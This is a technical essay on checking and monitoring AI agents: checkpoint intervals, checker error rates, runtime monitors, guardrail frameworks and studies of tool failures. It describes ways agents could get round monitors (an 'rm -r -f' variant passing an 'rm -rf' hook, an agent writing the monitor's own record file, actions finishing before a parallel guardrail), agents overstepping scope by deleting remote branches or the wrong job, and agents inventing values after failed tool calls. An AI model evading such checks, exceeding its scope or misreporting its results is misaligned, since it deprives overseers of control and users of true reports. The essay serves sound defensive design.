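Saving state without checking it can leave every saved copy corrupted. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) models a machine that suffers an error every 8.8 hours, takes about 18 minutes on average to detect it, and keeps only its last three saved states. When a save took ten minutes, the best interval between saves was about 100 minutes, and a ten-day job had a 1 in 2,617 chance of finding the error in all three copies. When a save took one minute, the best interval fell below 35 minutes and the risk rose to one half. The three copies then covered less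 than two hours, so an error was more likely to go undetected until no clean copy remained.

The same can happen to a harness that saves after every step and discards old copies. In the website run described earlier, the first error message came 21 steps after the mistake, so if the harness had kept only the last ten copies, all of them would have contained the wrong assumption. A perfect check before each save prevents this, because the newest approved copy is always free of errors.

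Saving an agent's state usually takes little work and checking it takes a lot, so a harness might save after every step but check only every 18. After a failed check, it could search the saved states for the last good one. Aupy and colleagues suggest a binary search, which tests the middle state and halves the range each time. With 18 saved states, this takes four or five checks, which is as much work as 16 to 20 steps, and avoids only about nine steps of rework on average. Redoing the whole segment is therefore less work. The search becomes worthwhile when segments are much longer or checks take much less work.

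### Checkers that make mistakes

In practice, a checker misses some errors and rejects some good work. A false alarm causes one unnecessary retry. A missed error is worse, because the harness saves the faulty state as if it were sound, and every later retry starts from that state.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for how far retries can help. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt is right, $\tau$ the chance that the checker accepts a right attempt, and $f$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the agent keeps trying until the checker accepts something, the accepted work is right with probability

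$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)}$$

More retries make it more likely that the checker accepts some attempt, but they don't change the fraction of accepted answers that are right. Suppose a checker accepts 90 per cent of right attempts and 20 per cent of wrong ones. If the agent gets a task right 30 per cent of the time, the accepted answer is right 66 per cent of the time, whether the agent is allowed five attempts or five thousand.

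The same checker gives much better results on the 18-step segments of the earlier example, where 83 per cent of attempts are correct before checking. About 96 per cent of the segments it accepts are correct. But the chance that ten accepted segments are all correct is only 65 per cent, so a 180-step run that passes every check is still wrong about a third of the time.

One remedy is to combine frequent light checks with rare thorough ones. Zhao, Guo and colleagues calculate an example in which the agent errs in 5 per cent of steps. A light check takes a fifth as much work as a step, misses 1 per cent of errors and rejects 5 per cent of good steps, while a perfect check takes as much work as two steps. Used alone, the perfect check works best about every five steps, and the total work is then equivalent to 1.81 steps per useful step. The light check alone has to run twice per step to keep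 the risk of a wrong result after 1,020 steps below 5 per cent, which brings the total to 1.63. Running the light check once per step and the perfect check every 51 steps lowers the total to 1.41 and leaves no errors. The combination takes the least work because the light check makes the 51-step segments likely to pass the perfect check. However, the assumed miss rate of 1 per cent is optimistic.

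Repeating a check helps only if the second verdict is fairly independent of the first, and Iyengar found that it often isn't. Eight language models judged answers to problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, and a third of the 11,015 wrong answers fooled at least six of them. Using the majority verdict of nine calls instead of a single call raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1 to 95.5 per cent, but also raised that of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent. The second increase is proportionally larger, so across the pooled answers, an accepted answer became slightly less likely to be right. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, most wrong answers did not fool most judges. There, using nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and with 64 attempts to choose from, success rose by 4.8 percentage points.

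False alarms matter most when the agent can't try again. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, Iyengar found that one agent solved 32.5 per cent of issues when it submitted its first patch, but 25.1 per cent when a language model had to approve the patch first. The checker rejected correct patches, and the agent had no second attempt. A check like this can still make sense before a payment, where doing nothing is much better than doing the wrong thing, but it makes little sense for a draft that someone will read anyway.

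A checker's error rates also depend on which model's work it checks, because better models make mistakes that are harder to spot. The original tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, accepted 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs written by the small model Vicuna-7B and 31 per cent of those written by GPT-4o. A developer who upgrades the agent but keeps the old tests should therefore measure the tests' error rates again before lengthening the interval between checks.

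### When a stronger check is worth its price

Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, give a rule for choosing between a cheap check and a thorough one. It comes from a mean-field model, which follows the average share of faulty work in a pipeline instead of following each agent. An agent receives work that is already faulty with probability $\mu$ (here a probability, not a time), and introduces an error of its own with probability $g$. A check can catch only the faults that the agent received. The thorough check pays for itself if

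$$\text{extra cost} \le \lambda(1-g)\mu \times \text{extra catch rate}$$

where $\lambda$ is the cost of a faulty output. The right-hand side is the harm that the better check prevents on average. The factor $1-g$ is there because catching an inherited fault achieves nothing if the agent then spoils the work itself.

Suppose a faulty output is as bad as 100 extra steps of work, agents spoil 1 per cent of their work, and a thorough reviewer catches 90 per cent of incoming faults while a simple test catches 60 per cent. If 10 per cent of incoming work is faulty, the reviewer is worth about three steps more than the test. If 1 per cent is faulty, the reviewer is worth only 0.3 steps more. This favours placing thorough checks where a lot of unchecked work has piled up or where a fault would do more harm.

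Earlier checks change the calculation, since they lower $\mu$. In a long pipeline where every check catches a share $\rho$ of inherited faults, the share of faulty work settles at

$$\frac{g}{g + \rho - g\rho}$$

With $g$ at 1 per cent, the share of work that is faulty is 1.7 per cent with the cheap test and 1.1 per cent with the thorough reviewer. Upgrading every check therefore removes only about as many faults as half a step adds. Without any checks, nearly all work is eventually faulty. Even perfect checks leave 1 per cent, because nobody has checked the last agent's work yet.

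The model also covers a check that uses few resources but depends on the same tool as the work, such as a test runner that may itself be broken. If a broken tool weakens this check but doesn't make the agents err more, the best policy is to use it until the evidence of a fault is strong enough, then switch to an independent check, or stop checking if the independent one would use too many resources. Anand and Singh tested this almost entirely on simulations of their own model, so the rule is useful for organising estimates but is weak evidence of how real pipelines behave.

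### Retries that repeat the same mistake

The simple model treats every retry as an independent attempt with the same chance of success. In practice, retries on the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. In Iyengar's data, the older model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved MATH problems 27 per cent of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96 per cent of them. Using its actual success rates on individual problems, the figure is 61 per cent, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

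Repeated mistakes can waste far more work than a badly chosen interval. With 18-step segments and a 1 per cent error rate, about 17 per cent of first attempts fail. If retries also fail 17 per cent of the time, the cost per useful step is 1.46, as in the table. If retries fail half the time, it is 1.63, and if they fail nine times in ten, it is 3.24. Shorter segments reduce the work lost in each failed retry but don't help the agent past the step where it is stuck, so a retry limit helps such runs more than a better interval does.

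### Steps that differ

Error rates also vary along a run. Zhao, Guo and colleagues prove that if the rate stays between two bounds, including after a retry, the expected cost lies between the formula's values at those bounds. With 18-step segments and a rate that stays between 0.5 and 3 per cent, the expected cost is between 1.34 and 2.11 per useful step.

The best interval between checks is shorter where mistakes are more likely. For a stretch of work with a 4 per cent error rate, it drops from 18 steps to 8. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues similarly argue that on hardware that fails mostly when new, the intervals should grow as the job goes on. Agents may need a similar schedule, since the decisive mistakes in failed runs tend to come early. But the studies that found this located one decisive mistake per failed run and did not measure the error rate at each step, so they are weak evidence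 for such a schedule.

Failures also come in clusters. Young noticed this in 1974 and blamed it on failed repairs: "you think you have the cause of the failure fixed, but you don't." Later researchers designed schedules for supercomputers that switch to a shorter interval during these clusters. A harness could do the same after a failed check and return to the normal interval once a few segments have passed.

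The interval between checks can only be a target, because a check may fall due when an agent is halfway through an edit, and most tests aren't useful on a half-finished edit. It makes more sense to check once the agent has finished that piece of work. In workflows with parallel branches, checking where the results are combined is often better than checking after a fixed number of steps.

Developers also have some control over the size of a step. Zhao, Guo and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 linked mathematics problems. It got every problem right in 64 of 70 chains when it solved a whole chain in one call, and in all 70 when it solved one problem per call, saw only what that problem needed, and had each answer checked. The second method used about two and a half times as many input tokens. The methods differ in more than the checks, so the gain is not all due to checking, but a single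 call leaves no room for checks between problems.

### Effects that cannot be redone

These calculations all measure the harm of a mistake by the work needed to redo it. For a payment or a deleted database, the harm may be much larger, and retrying can't undo it. Suppose the harm equals $H$ steps of work. A perfect check just before the action is worthwhile if the chance of an undetected mistake, multiplied by $H$, exceeds the work the check takes, measured in steps. With a 1 per cent error rate per step and a check that takes as much work as four steps, $H$ must exceed about 24 if 18 steps have passed since the last check, or 400 if only one has. Few important actions would have an $H$ below 24, so the check belongs just before the action, regardless of the regular interval.

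Retrying an action that has already reached the outside world can cause harm. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes a program that gets no reply to a request and sends it again. If only the reply was lost, the recipient now has the request twice. The network treats these as different messages, and only the application can recognize them as duplicates. An agent that retries this way could pay the same invoice twice.

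"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is mainly about where a computer system should check for errors, and its central example is copying a file from one computer to another. The first computer reads the file from its disk and splits it into packets, the network carries them, and the second computer reassembles the file and writes it to its own disk. The file can be damaged at any of these stages. The designers could guard each stage separately. Alternatively, the second computer can read the finished copy back from its disk, calculate a checksum (a short number that depends on the whole content) and send it to the first computer, which compares it with the original's checksum. The program declares the transfer complete only if the two match. Even a perfect network would remove only one source of damage, so the program needs the final comparison anyway.

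A network at M.I.T. verified a checksum on every hop between gateways, the computers that link local networks, and programmers assumed that this made transfers reliable. But no checksum covered the data while it sat inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied in its memory. It damaged many source files of an operating system before the owners found out, and the owners had to correct the files by hand from old printouts.

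Intermediate checks are still worth having. If a network loses one message in a hundred and the only check comes at the end, the expected transfer time grows exponentially with the length of the file, by the same factor $\exp(bk)$ as before. A file of 500 packets would need about 150 attempts, whereas checking each packet lets the sender resend only the lost ones. Saltzer and colleagues conclude that early checks serve to improve performance and needn't be perfect, since correctness depends on the final check.

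The case for a final check also applies to agents. In the fuel report, the agent could read every cell correctly, pass a check at every tool call, and still compare the wrong quarters during synthesis, much as the gateway scrambled data between two successful checks.

The claim that early checks only improve performance applies less well to agents, because it assumes a final check as reliable as a checksum. Someone who reviews a long report has no correct original to compare it with. If that reviewer misses a fifth of the faults, an early check that removes some of them improves the report's accuracy as well as performance. An agent can also take several irreversible actions in one run, and each needs its own final check, whereas a file transfer needs only one.

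## Which rules can be enforced while an agent is running?

Many sensible rules can't be settled by a check just before a payment or a merge. For example, an agent that is halfway through its work and has run no tests hasn't broken the rule "the agent must test its code", because it may still run them later. Computer scientists worked out decades ago which rules one program can enforce by watching another run, and their results determine where many checks on agents have to go.

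### A monitor's three verdicts

Runtime verification means testing a rule against the events of a run while the run is in progress. A program called a monitor reads the events so far and returns one of three verdicts. "Satisfied" means the rule holds however the run continues, "violated" means no continuation can make it hold, and "undecided" means the answer depends on what happens next.

Suppose a company lets a coding agent merge its changes into the company's main code. The table follows six events under two possible rules.

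| Event | "The agent eventually runs the tests" | "No merge unless the tests have passed since the last edit" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent edits the code | Undecided | Undecided |
| 2. The tests pass | Satisfied | Undecided |
| 3. The agent edits the code again | Satisfied | Undecided |
| 4. The agent asks to merge | Satisfied | Violated if the merge goes ahead |
| 5. The tests pass | Satisfied | Undecided |
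| 6. The agent asks to merge | Satisfied | Undecided |

Under the first rule, the harness never has a reason to step in. After event 1 the agent could still run the tests, and from event 2 on the rule is permanently satisfied, even though the merge request at event 4 contains an untested edit. Under the second rule, the harness blocks the merge at event 4, the agent runs the tests again, and the harness allows the merge at event 6. Because the blocked merge never took place, the verdict goes back to "undecided". It stays there for the rest of the run because a later merge could always break the rule, so a gate has to treat "undecided" as permission.

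To apply the second rule, the monitor only needs to store whether the tests have passed since the last edit. An edit sets this value to false, a passing test run sets it to true, and the gate checks it whenever the agent requests a merge.

### Safety rules and liveness rules

The merge rule is a safety rule, which in this field means a rule that some bad thing never happens, whether or not the bad thing is dangerous. "The agent eventually runs the tests" is a liveness rule, which requires some good thing to happen but sets no deadline. Whenever a run $\sigma$ breaks a safety rule, there is a step $i$ at which the breach becomes final. If $\sigma_{\le i}$ stands for the first $i$ events and $\tau$ for any continuation, then

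$$\sigma \text{ breaks the rule} \implies \exists i \; \forall \tau : \; \sigma_{\le i}\,\tau \text{ breaks the rule}$$

In the example, $i$ would be 4 if the merge went ahead. A liveness rule has no such step, because every finite record can still continue in a way that satisfies the rule.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) proves that a monitor can enforce only safety rules if all it can do is watch a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. Such a monitor has no information about the program's future steps, so it can't allow a breach on the chance that a later step will make up for it, and it has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

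A developer who wants an agent to test its code has to state this as a safety rule, and the wording determines where the check goes. The check goes at the commit for "no merge unless the tests have passed since the last edit", when the agent presents its work for "no finishing unless the tests have passed since the last edit", and at a fixed interval for "no more than 20 steps after an edit without a test run".

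The merge version is the easiest to enforce strictly, because a harness can refuse a merge indefinitely and the main code stays as it was. It can't refuse forever to let an agent finish, because an agent that never ran the tests would never stop. Claude Code therefore limits refusals by its hooks, which are checks or other actions that run automatically at set points in a session. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, if a hook sends an agent back to work eight times in a row and the agent calls no tool in between, Claude Code overrides the next refusal and ends the turn. Under the merge version, though, an agent that never asks to merge can still hand untested code to its user, so a developer may need both checks.

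Safety rules also can't ensure that an agent finishes its task, because an agent that does nothing obeys all of them. In one of Schneider's examples, a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before providing it, but no safety rule can prevent the seller from stopping work.

### Events that a monitor can't prevent

Some safety rules are still unenforceable because a monitor can predict the violation but cannot prevent it. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a shared resource. Halting the program doesn't prevent a violation, because time keeps passing. It does if the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds. Similarly, a harness can enforce "run the tests within 20 steps of an edit", but it can only report a breach of "run the tests within ten minutes".

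Basin and colleagues (2012) refined the theory of enforcement by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. An agent's harness can prevent tool calls if it checks them before running them, but it can only observe a tool's reply or a human colleague's edit. Some rules that involve both kinds of action are still enforceable. For example, if a rule says that code must pass its tests after the last change before it can be merged, and a colleague edits the code after the tests pass, the monitor can note the edit and block the merge. "Nobody else edits the code while the agent works" is also a safety rule, but the harness can't enforce it because it can't prevent the colleague's edit. A useful test for any proposed rule is whether the harness can refuse the event that would complete a violation.

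Other rules can't be enforced during a run because a single run doesn't contain enough information to check them. Suppose an agent may read a salary file, but its emails must reveal nothing from it. The agent then writes in an email that money is tight this year. Whether that reveals anything depends on what the agent would have written if the salaries had been different, and the monitor has only the email it did write. A developer can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as "no email after reading the file", which is close to Schneider's main example. This prevents the leak but also blocks emails that have nothing to do with salaries.

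The monitor has to recognise every form a forbidden event can take. A sample hook in Anthropic's documentation blocks any command containing the text `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. The command `rm -r -f` does the same thing and gets past this hook, though Claude Code's normal permission rules still apply to it. An agent might also merge code with a git command, through a website's programming interface, or by running a script it wrote an hour earlier. It's often easier to put the check at a point all these methods must go through, such as the server that holds the main code.

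The agent must also be unable to alter the monitor or the monitor's memory. If the monitor uses an ordinary file in the agent's workspace to record that the tests have passed, the agent can write that record itself. Claude Code lets an organisation define hooks in centrally managed settings, and user or project settings can't switch those hooks off.

### Monitors that change what the agent does

Schneider's result covers monitors that can only allow a step or halt the program. Later researchers modelled monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert others, and proved that these monitors can enforce some rules that aren't safety rules. A harness can easily work this way. When the agent asks to merge untested code, the harness can hold the request, run the tests itself, and merge the code if they pass, so the tests run even if the agent wouldn't have run them.

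Agent-C, a research system that Dantas and colleagues describe in their survey, enforces rules about the order of actions by steering the model while it is still writing a tool call. With Agent-C, GPT-5 followed the rules in 100 per cent of cases, up from 83.7 per cent. Its task-completion score also rose, from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent, because the system replaces a forbidden call with a permitted one instead of just refusing. Replacement doesn't always work this well, since the new action has effects of its own, and there may be no obvious permitted substitute for a payment to the wrong person.

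### Why not check the whole plan first?

An agent doesn't need a monitor for a rule if a developer can prove before the run that no possible sequence of actions breaks it. Such proofs are practical for fixed workflows. AgentProof, another system in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, turns a workflow into a graph and checks every path through it. This takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. Of the 18 workflows tested, 27 per cent had structural defects and 55 per cent failed a policy on human approval gates.

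An agent that chooses its own steps has no such graph. Exhaustive checking has to cover every state the agent could reach, and the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the plan. If an agent can choose among 20 actions at each step, there are 3.2 million possible five-step plans and about $10^{39}$ thirty-step plans. Existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, according to Dantas and colleagues, whereas repairing real software can take more than 100 actions and autonomous research more than 500.

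The survey puts the number of choices per step much higher, at the roughly 100,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary. This overstates the problem, because many different wordings lead to the same tool call. But even 20 choices are far too many. A more basic obstacle is that an agent picks step 40 after reading the result of step 39, so there is no complete plan to check at the start.

A monitor avoids the explosion because it follows only the run that happens. For a rule like the merge rule, each new event takes the same small amount of work however long the run is. However, a monitor can allow a step that leads to a dead end. For example, if no rule forbids deleting the test environment, the monitor will let an agent delete it to save disk space. The agent can then no longer run the tests, so it can no longer merge.

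ProbGuard predicts violations by learning from earlier runs how likely each situation is to lead to one. In simulated driving, it gave up to 15.84 seconds' warning without false alarms. It needs earlier runs from the same domain, and its developers have tested it only on driving and household tasks. Dantas and colleagues also suggest verifying only the dangerous parts of a plan, such as logins and payments. That seems sensible, but nobody has yet shown that it works on long runs.

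### A rule language for agents

Developers can write monitors in ordinary code, but a dedicated language makes the rules easier to read and review. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents one in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger fires when the agent is about to act, when something in its surroundings has changed, or when the agent has finished. The check is a condition that must hold for the rule to apply. The enforcement is the response, which can be stopping the agent, asking the user, having a language model examine the situation, or carrying out a prepared action.

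In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to send 100 dollars to Bob. The user's son is called Bob, but so might a new colleague be. A rule with the transfer as its trigger therefore checks whether the recipient is a family member, and if not, the agent has to get the user's confirmation. The merge rule would look like this:

```
rule @tested_merge
trigger Merge
check !tests_passed_since_last_edit
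enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Most of the rule's content is in the name `tests_passed_since_last_edit`, which stands for a function that the developer has to write separately, because AgentSpec's grammar has no word for "since". Temporal logic, the standard mathematical notation for rules about sequences, does have one:

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{merge} \Rightarrow (\neg\,\text{edit} \;\mathbf{S}\; \text{pass})\big)$$

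Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step" and $\mathbf{S}$ means "since", so the formula allows a merge only if there has been no edit since the tests last passed. The AgentSpec version is easier to read, but a reviewer also has to read the function to know what it enforces.

AgentSpec, a language for writing rules that constrain agents as they run, works with LangChain and other toolkits, and evaluating a rule takes milliseconds. With handwritten rules, it stopped over 90 per cent of unsafe code executions in tests. Wang, Poskitt and Sun also had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, write the rules. For household robots, 96 per cent of the actions o1's rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71 per cent of the hazards. For driving, they prevented law-breaking in five of eight scenarios.

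A monitor enforces a rule exactly as written, including any mistakes. Automatic translation from English makes such mistakes hard to notice. In a benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, 96.1 per cent of GPT-4o's translations into a formal planning language were grammatically valid, but only 24.8 per cent had the right meaning. Newer models probably do better. Asking the user about ambiguities raised the accuracy of another tool's translations into temporal logic from 44.4 to 86.1 per cent.

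### Where current frameworks let a check run

Whether a developer can put a check at the right moment depends on the framework. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* covers the Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents in which automatic checks are called guardrails. The SDK's *Guardrails* page explains when these checks run. Cloudera's *Guardrails in Agent Studio* describes the checks on a commercial data platform.

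| Framework and type of check | When it runs | Can it block? | Does the agent wait for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents SDK: input guardrail | When the user's request arrives | Yes, it ends the run | Not by default |
| Agents SDK: tool guardrail | Before and after a call to a custom tool | Before the call, yes; afterwards it can replace the result or end the run | Yes |
| Agents SDK: human approval | Before a tool that the developer has marked | Yes | Yes |
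| Agents SDK: output guardrail | After the last agent has finished | Yes, but only the output | The agent has already finished |
| Claude Code: `PreToolUse` hook | Before a tool call | Yes | Yes, by default |
| Claude Code: `PostToolUse` hook | After a successful tool call | No, but it can send the agent a message | Yes, by default |
| Claude Code: `Stop` hook | When the agent finishes responding | Yes, up to the cap | Yes, by default |
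| Claude Code: background hook | At any of these moments | No | No |
| Cloudera Agent Studio | Before and after a model call, and before and after a tool call | Yes, or it can mask sensitive data | Yes |
| AgentSpec | Before an action, after a change of state, or at the end | Yes | Yes |

LangGraph can interrupt a run and wait for a person's approval, much like the Agents SDK. In both, an approval can go out of date before the action runs.

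Enforcing the merge rule takes two Claude Code hooks. A `PostToolUse` hook can't undo an edit, but it can record each edit and each time the tests pass. A `PreToolUse` hook then reads that record and blocks the merge if the tests haven't passed since the last edit. The record should come from the hooks rather than the session's transcript file, which Anthropic warns can lag behind the conversation.

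Each type of guardrail in the Agents SDK covers only part of a workflow. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output, so neither checks agents in the middle of the chain. Tool guardrails don't apply to handoffs or to built-in tools such as the one that runs shell commands. If an agent merges code from the shell, a guardrail on a custom merge tool won't run. OpenAI recommends requiring human approval for shell commands and other actions with side effects, and putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

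### What gets through while a guardrail is still running

By default, an input guardrail in the Agents SDK starts at the same time as the agent and runs in parallel, which makes the first response faster. If the guardrail finds a problem, the SDK halts the agent, but by then the agent "may have already consumed tokens and executed tools".

A guardrail that runs in parallel with an agent can't prevent any action that takes effect before the guardrail finishes its check. For example, a customer-service agent might cancel an order after one and a half seconds, while the guardrail takes two seconds to decide that the request is fraudulent. The guardrail then stops the run, and the program reports that it has blocked the request. But the order has already been cancelled, and anyone who reads the report has no reason to investigate.

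The developer can set the guardrail to blocking mode, in which the agent starts only after the guardrail has finished. A two-second wait before each reply is annoying in a chat, but one such wait at the start of a three-hour run makes no practical difference, so developers have little reason to use the parallel default for a long-running agent's input check.

If an agent waits for a two-second check at every tool call, 500 calls take about 17 minutes longer. Developers can avoid most of this delay by letting the agent read and think while the check runs. The agent then waits only before an action with outside effects, so a false request wastes some tokens but doesn't cancel an order.

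Background hooks in Claude Code need the same kind of backstop, because the agent keeps working while they run. In Anthropic's example, a hook runs the test suite every time the agent writes a source file. The results reach the agent on the next turn of the conversation, and it could merge the code before then. Background tests still help the agent catch mistakes early, but only a gate at the merge can make it wait for the results.

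### When the check itself breaks

A monitor can also crash, hang or fail to start, leaving the harness without a verdict. On most events, Claude Code then carries out the action. If a developer mistypes the path to a hook's script, the hook never runs and every call goes through with only an error notice. Exit code 1, which programs conventionally use to signal an error, also normally lets the action go ahead, because hooks use exit code 2 to block an action.

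Since version 2.1.295, developers can set `onFailure` to `"block"`, so that a hook that crashes or times out stops the action. Anthropic suggests testing this by leaving out the hook's script and asking the agent to run a harmless command, which Claude Code should block. The setting has no effect on `Stop` hooks, because blocking a stop sends the agent back to work, and the agent can't repair a hook that won't run.

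The better default depends on the action. A broken style checker shouldn't hold up an agent overnight, but a broken fraud check should hold up a payment. For security testing, where an agent may attack only systems its client has agreed to, OpenAI advises developers to block the action if the review times out or becomes unavailable.

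## What can a check at a tool call catch?

A check before a tool call can prevent the action, while a check afterwards can examine both the call and its result. Each catches some errors but cannot catch others.

| Check | Stops, for example | Misses, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Before: format | A word in a field that takes a number | The wrong number |
| Before: permission | A deletion by an agent that may only read | Deletion of the wrong file by an agent that may delete |
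| Before: scope | A deletion on a shared server when the user wanted a local clean-up | A requested edit that rests on a misdiagnosis |
| Before: origin of the arguments | An invented order number | A real order number that belongs to another customer |
| After: exit status | A command that crashed | A folder search that finds nothing and still reports success |
| After: empty or stale result | An exchange rate from last year | Current data that answers a different question |
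| After: intended change | A file that never reached the disk | A correctly saved file with the wrong figure in it |

Most errors in the last column are well-formed calls based on a false premise. In the website run with the silent `cd`, every command that wrote a page was valid, permitted and within the task, and every page reached the disk.

### Scope and the origin of arguments

Ordinary program logic can check format and permissions. Scope is harder to check because it requires interpreting what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the local copies. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the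 job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

The in-car assistant described earlier blocks any identifier that the agent has never observed. That rule would have allowed the second deletion, because the agent had just read the job's name in a search result. A stricter rule could require the user to have named the job, but it would also block a lot of useful work, since agents constantly look up identifiers that their users don't know.

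Anthropic's automated reviewer can't check where the values in a tool call came from, such as whether the agent found a job number in a search or made it up. The reviewer reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving something, and removes tool results because an attacker may have hidden instructions in them.

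### Twelve ways for a tool to fail

In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) tested how agents handle tool faults. Their software records a normal run, then repeats it with one tool response replaced by a fault and the rest unchanged. They sorted twelve faults into three groups by how visible they are to the agent, and wrote or adapted ten scenarios for each fault, 120 in all.

| Group | Faults | Average passes out of 40 |
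|---|---|---|
| Tool execution | Timeout, server error, refused permission, renamed field | 36.8 |
| Data quality | Stale data, contradictory data, answer to a different question, empty result | 19.0 |
| Security | Hidden instruction, poisoned tool description, false claim, instruction to send data to an attacker | 36.8 |

An agent can pass the check without finishing the task. If a tool call times out, the agent has to report the problem instead of inventing a value. If the call returns an empty result, the agent has to treat the information as missing, not as proof that nothing exists.

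The five configurations passed between 77 (Llama 3.3 70B) and 105 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) scenarios, and all did worst on data quality. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, with the year in its own field. Three configurations presented the 2011 figure as current.

Every configuration handled timeouts easily except Llama, which passed three of ten. The configurations averaged 4.2 passes on empty results, ranging from one each for Llama and GPT-4.1 mini to nine for DeepSeek, so better models may need less help with empty results. Mazumder and Lia wrote all the data-quality scenarios themselves but took most of the tool-execution ones from an existing benchmark. Some of the gap between the two groups may come from differences in how hard the scenarios are.

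### Why an empty result is harder to handle than a timeout

A timeout shows that the call failed, so the harness can repeat it. An automatic retry raised Llama's passes on timeouts from three to ten. On empty results it raised them only from one to two, because the same query normally gets the same empty reply. An empty reply can mean that nothing matches or that the service couldn't interpret the query, and nothing in the reply shows which.

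*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found this ambiguity in live commercial services. A search of one service for people at the level of `vp` in companies of a certain size returned 28,417 results. The same search with `vice_president` returned no results and no error message, because the service doesn't use that term. Writing the company size as `51-200` instead of `51,200` was more dangerous. The service ignored the size filter and returned 160,884 people, exactly as many as with no size filter. A check for empty results would flag the failed `vice_president` search but not this one.

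When a wrong term led to a failure, agents across twelve models noticed the problem in 12 per cent of cases and repaired it in none. In 41 per cent of cases, they told the user that no such records existed.

A check before the call works much better, provided a program can read the rule. When the service's formal description listed the accepted values or formats, malformed calls returned an explicit error in 111 of 111 cases. When only a sentence for human readers described them, 44 of 61 malformed calls failed silently. In the test with agents, adding the accepted terms to the formal description reduced failures from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89.

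Developers who can't change the description can still check afterwards whether the service applied the filter by repeating the query without it. If the results are the same, the service probably ignored the filter. Li and colleagues used this comparison to measure the services, and a harness could run it on important queries by making one extra call for each.

An explicit error signal also changes what agents tell their users. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that only a tool could supply, then made the tool fail. They counted a response as dishonest if it presented an unsupported value or gave a false reason for having none. With a typical set of instructions, no responses were dishonest after a timeout or a server error. When the tool reported "ok" but had blacked out the value, 45.3 per cent were dishonest.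 When the tool returned empty results, only 8.1 per cent were, probably because the questions asked for exact values, such as a bank balance, and "no rows returned" doesn't look like one.

Adding one sentence to the instructions, which required the model to declare the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, cut the overall rate from 14.1 to 0.87 per cent. The harness can read this declaration with a simple text search. But the declaration helps only if the model can detect that something is missing. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out that a search tool can't detect its own failure, so it has no error to report.

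### Checks that need no model

Many of these checks take a few lines of code. The pilot by Afoud and Wu, which raised a small model's score from zero to eight out of ten questions, used seven program checks on answers. They test, for example, whether an answer exists, whether it is a tool's error message, and whether it is the right type, such as a person for a question that begins with "who". Across the logged runs, the program checks rejected 24 outputs, and eight of those rejections led to a different answer that passed. Judgements by a language model, which each took an extra model call, added three rejections and one correction.

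The pilot was very narrow, with five short lookup questions and one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each question ran twice, and the second run reproduced the first exactly, so eight of ten amounts to four of five questions. The loop guards described earlier may also account for much of the gain. No run gave a confident wrong answer, so the pilot provides no evidence about silent errors. In informal trials with larger models, agents did give such answers, and some of those answers passed every program check before a model judge rejected them.

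Program checks can miss a mismatch between steps, as one failed run shows. The agent had to name the son of a navigator who had explored the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. It correctly found Esparza's birthplace in Mexico. Its second step should have identified a navigator but returned the wrong man, Giovanni Battista Caviglia. The third step was to find who had explored the east coast of "the region" found in step two, but step two had found a person. The agent answered James Cook. Each result was non-empty, of the expected type and present in a retrieved text, so every check passed. Comparing each step's output with what the next step needed would have exposed the mismatch.

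### Asking a person before every call

Whether a call is in scope depends on what the user wants, so many harnesses ask the user, who nearly always agrees. Users approved 93 per cent of Claude Code's prompts according to Anthropic's first account of its automated reviewer, and 97 per cent according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, which suggests that they do refuse things when they stop to read them.

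Many developers say they approve agents' actions without close review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48 per cent of surveyed practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them, and 21 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that 64 per cent of 203 developers often approve at least one type of action without close review, as do 61 per cent of those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code. Reading the code later is a poor substitute for checking the action, because an action such as opening a file of passwords may leave no trace in the code.

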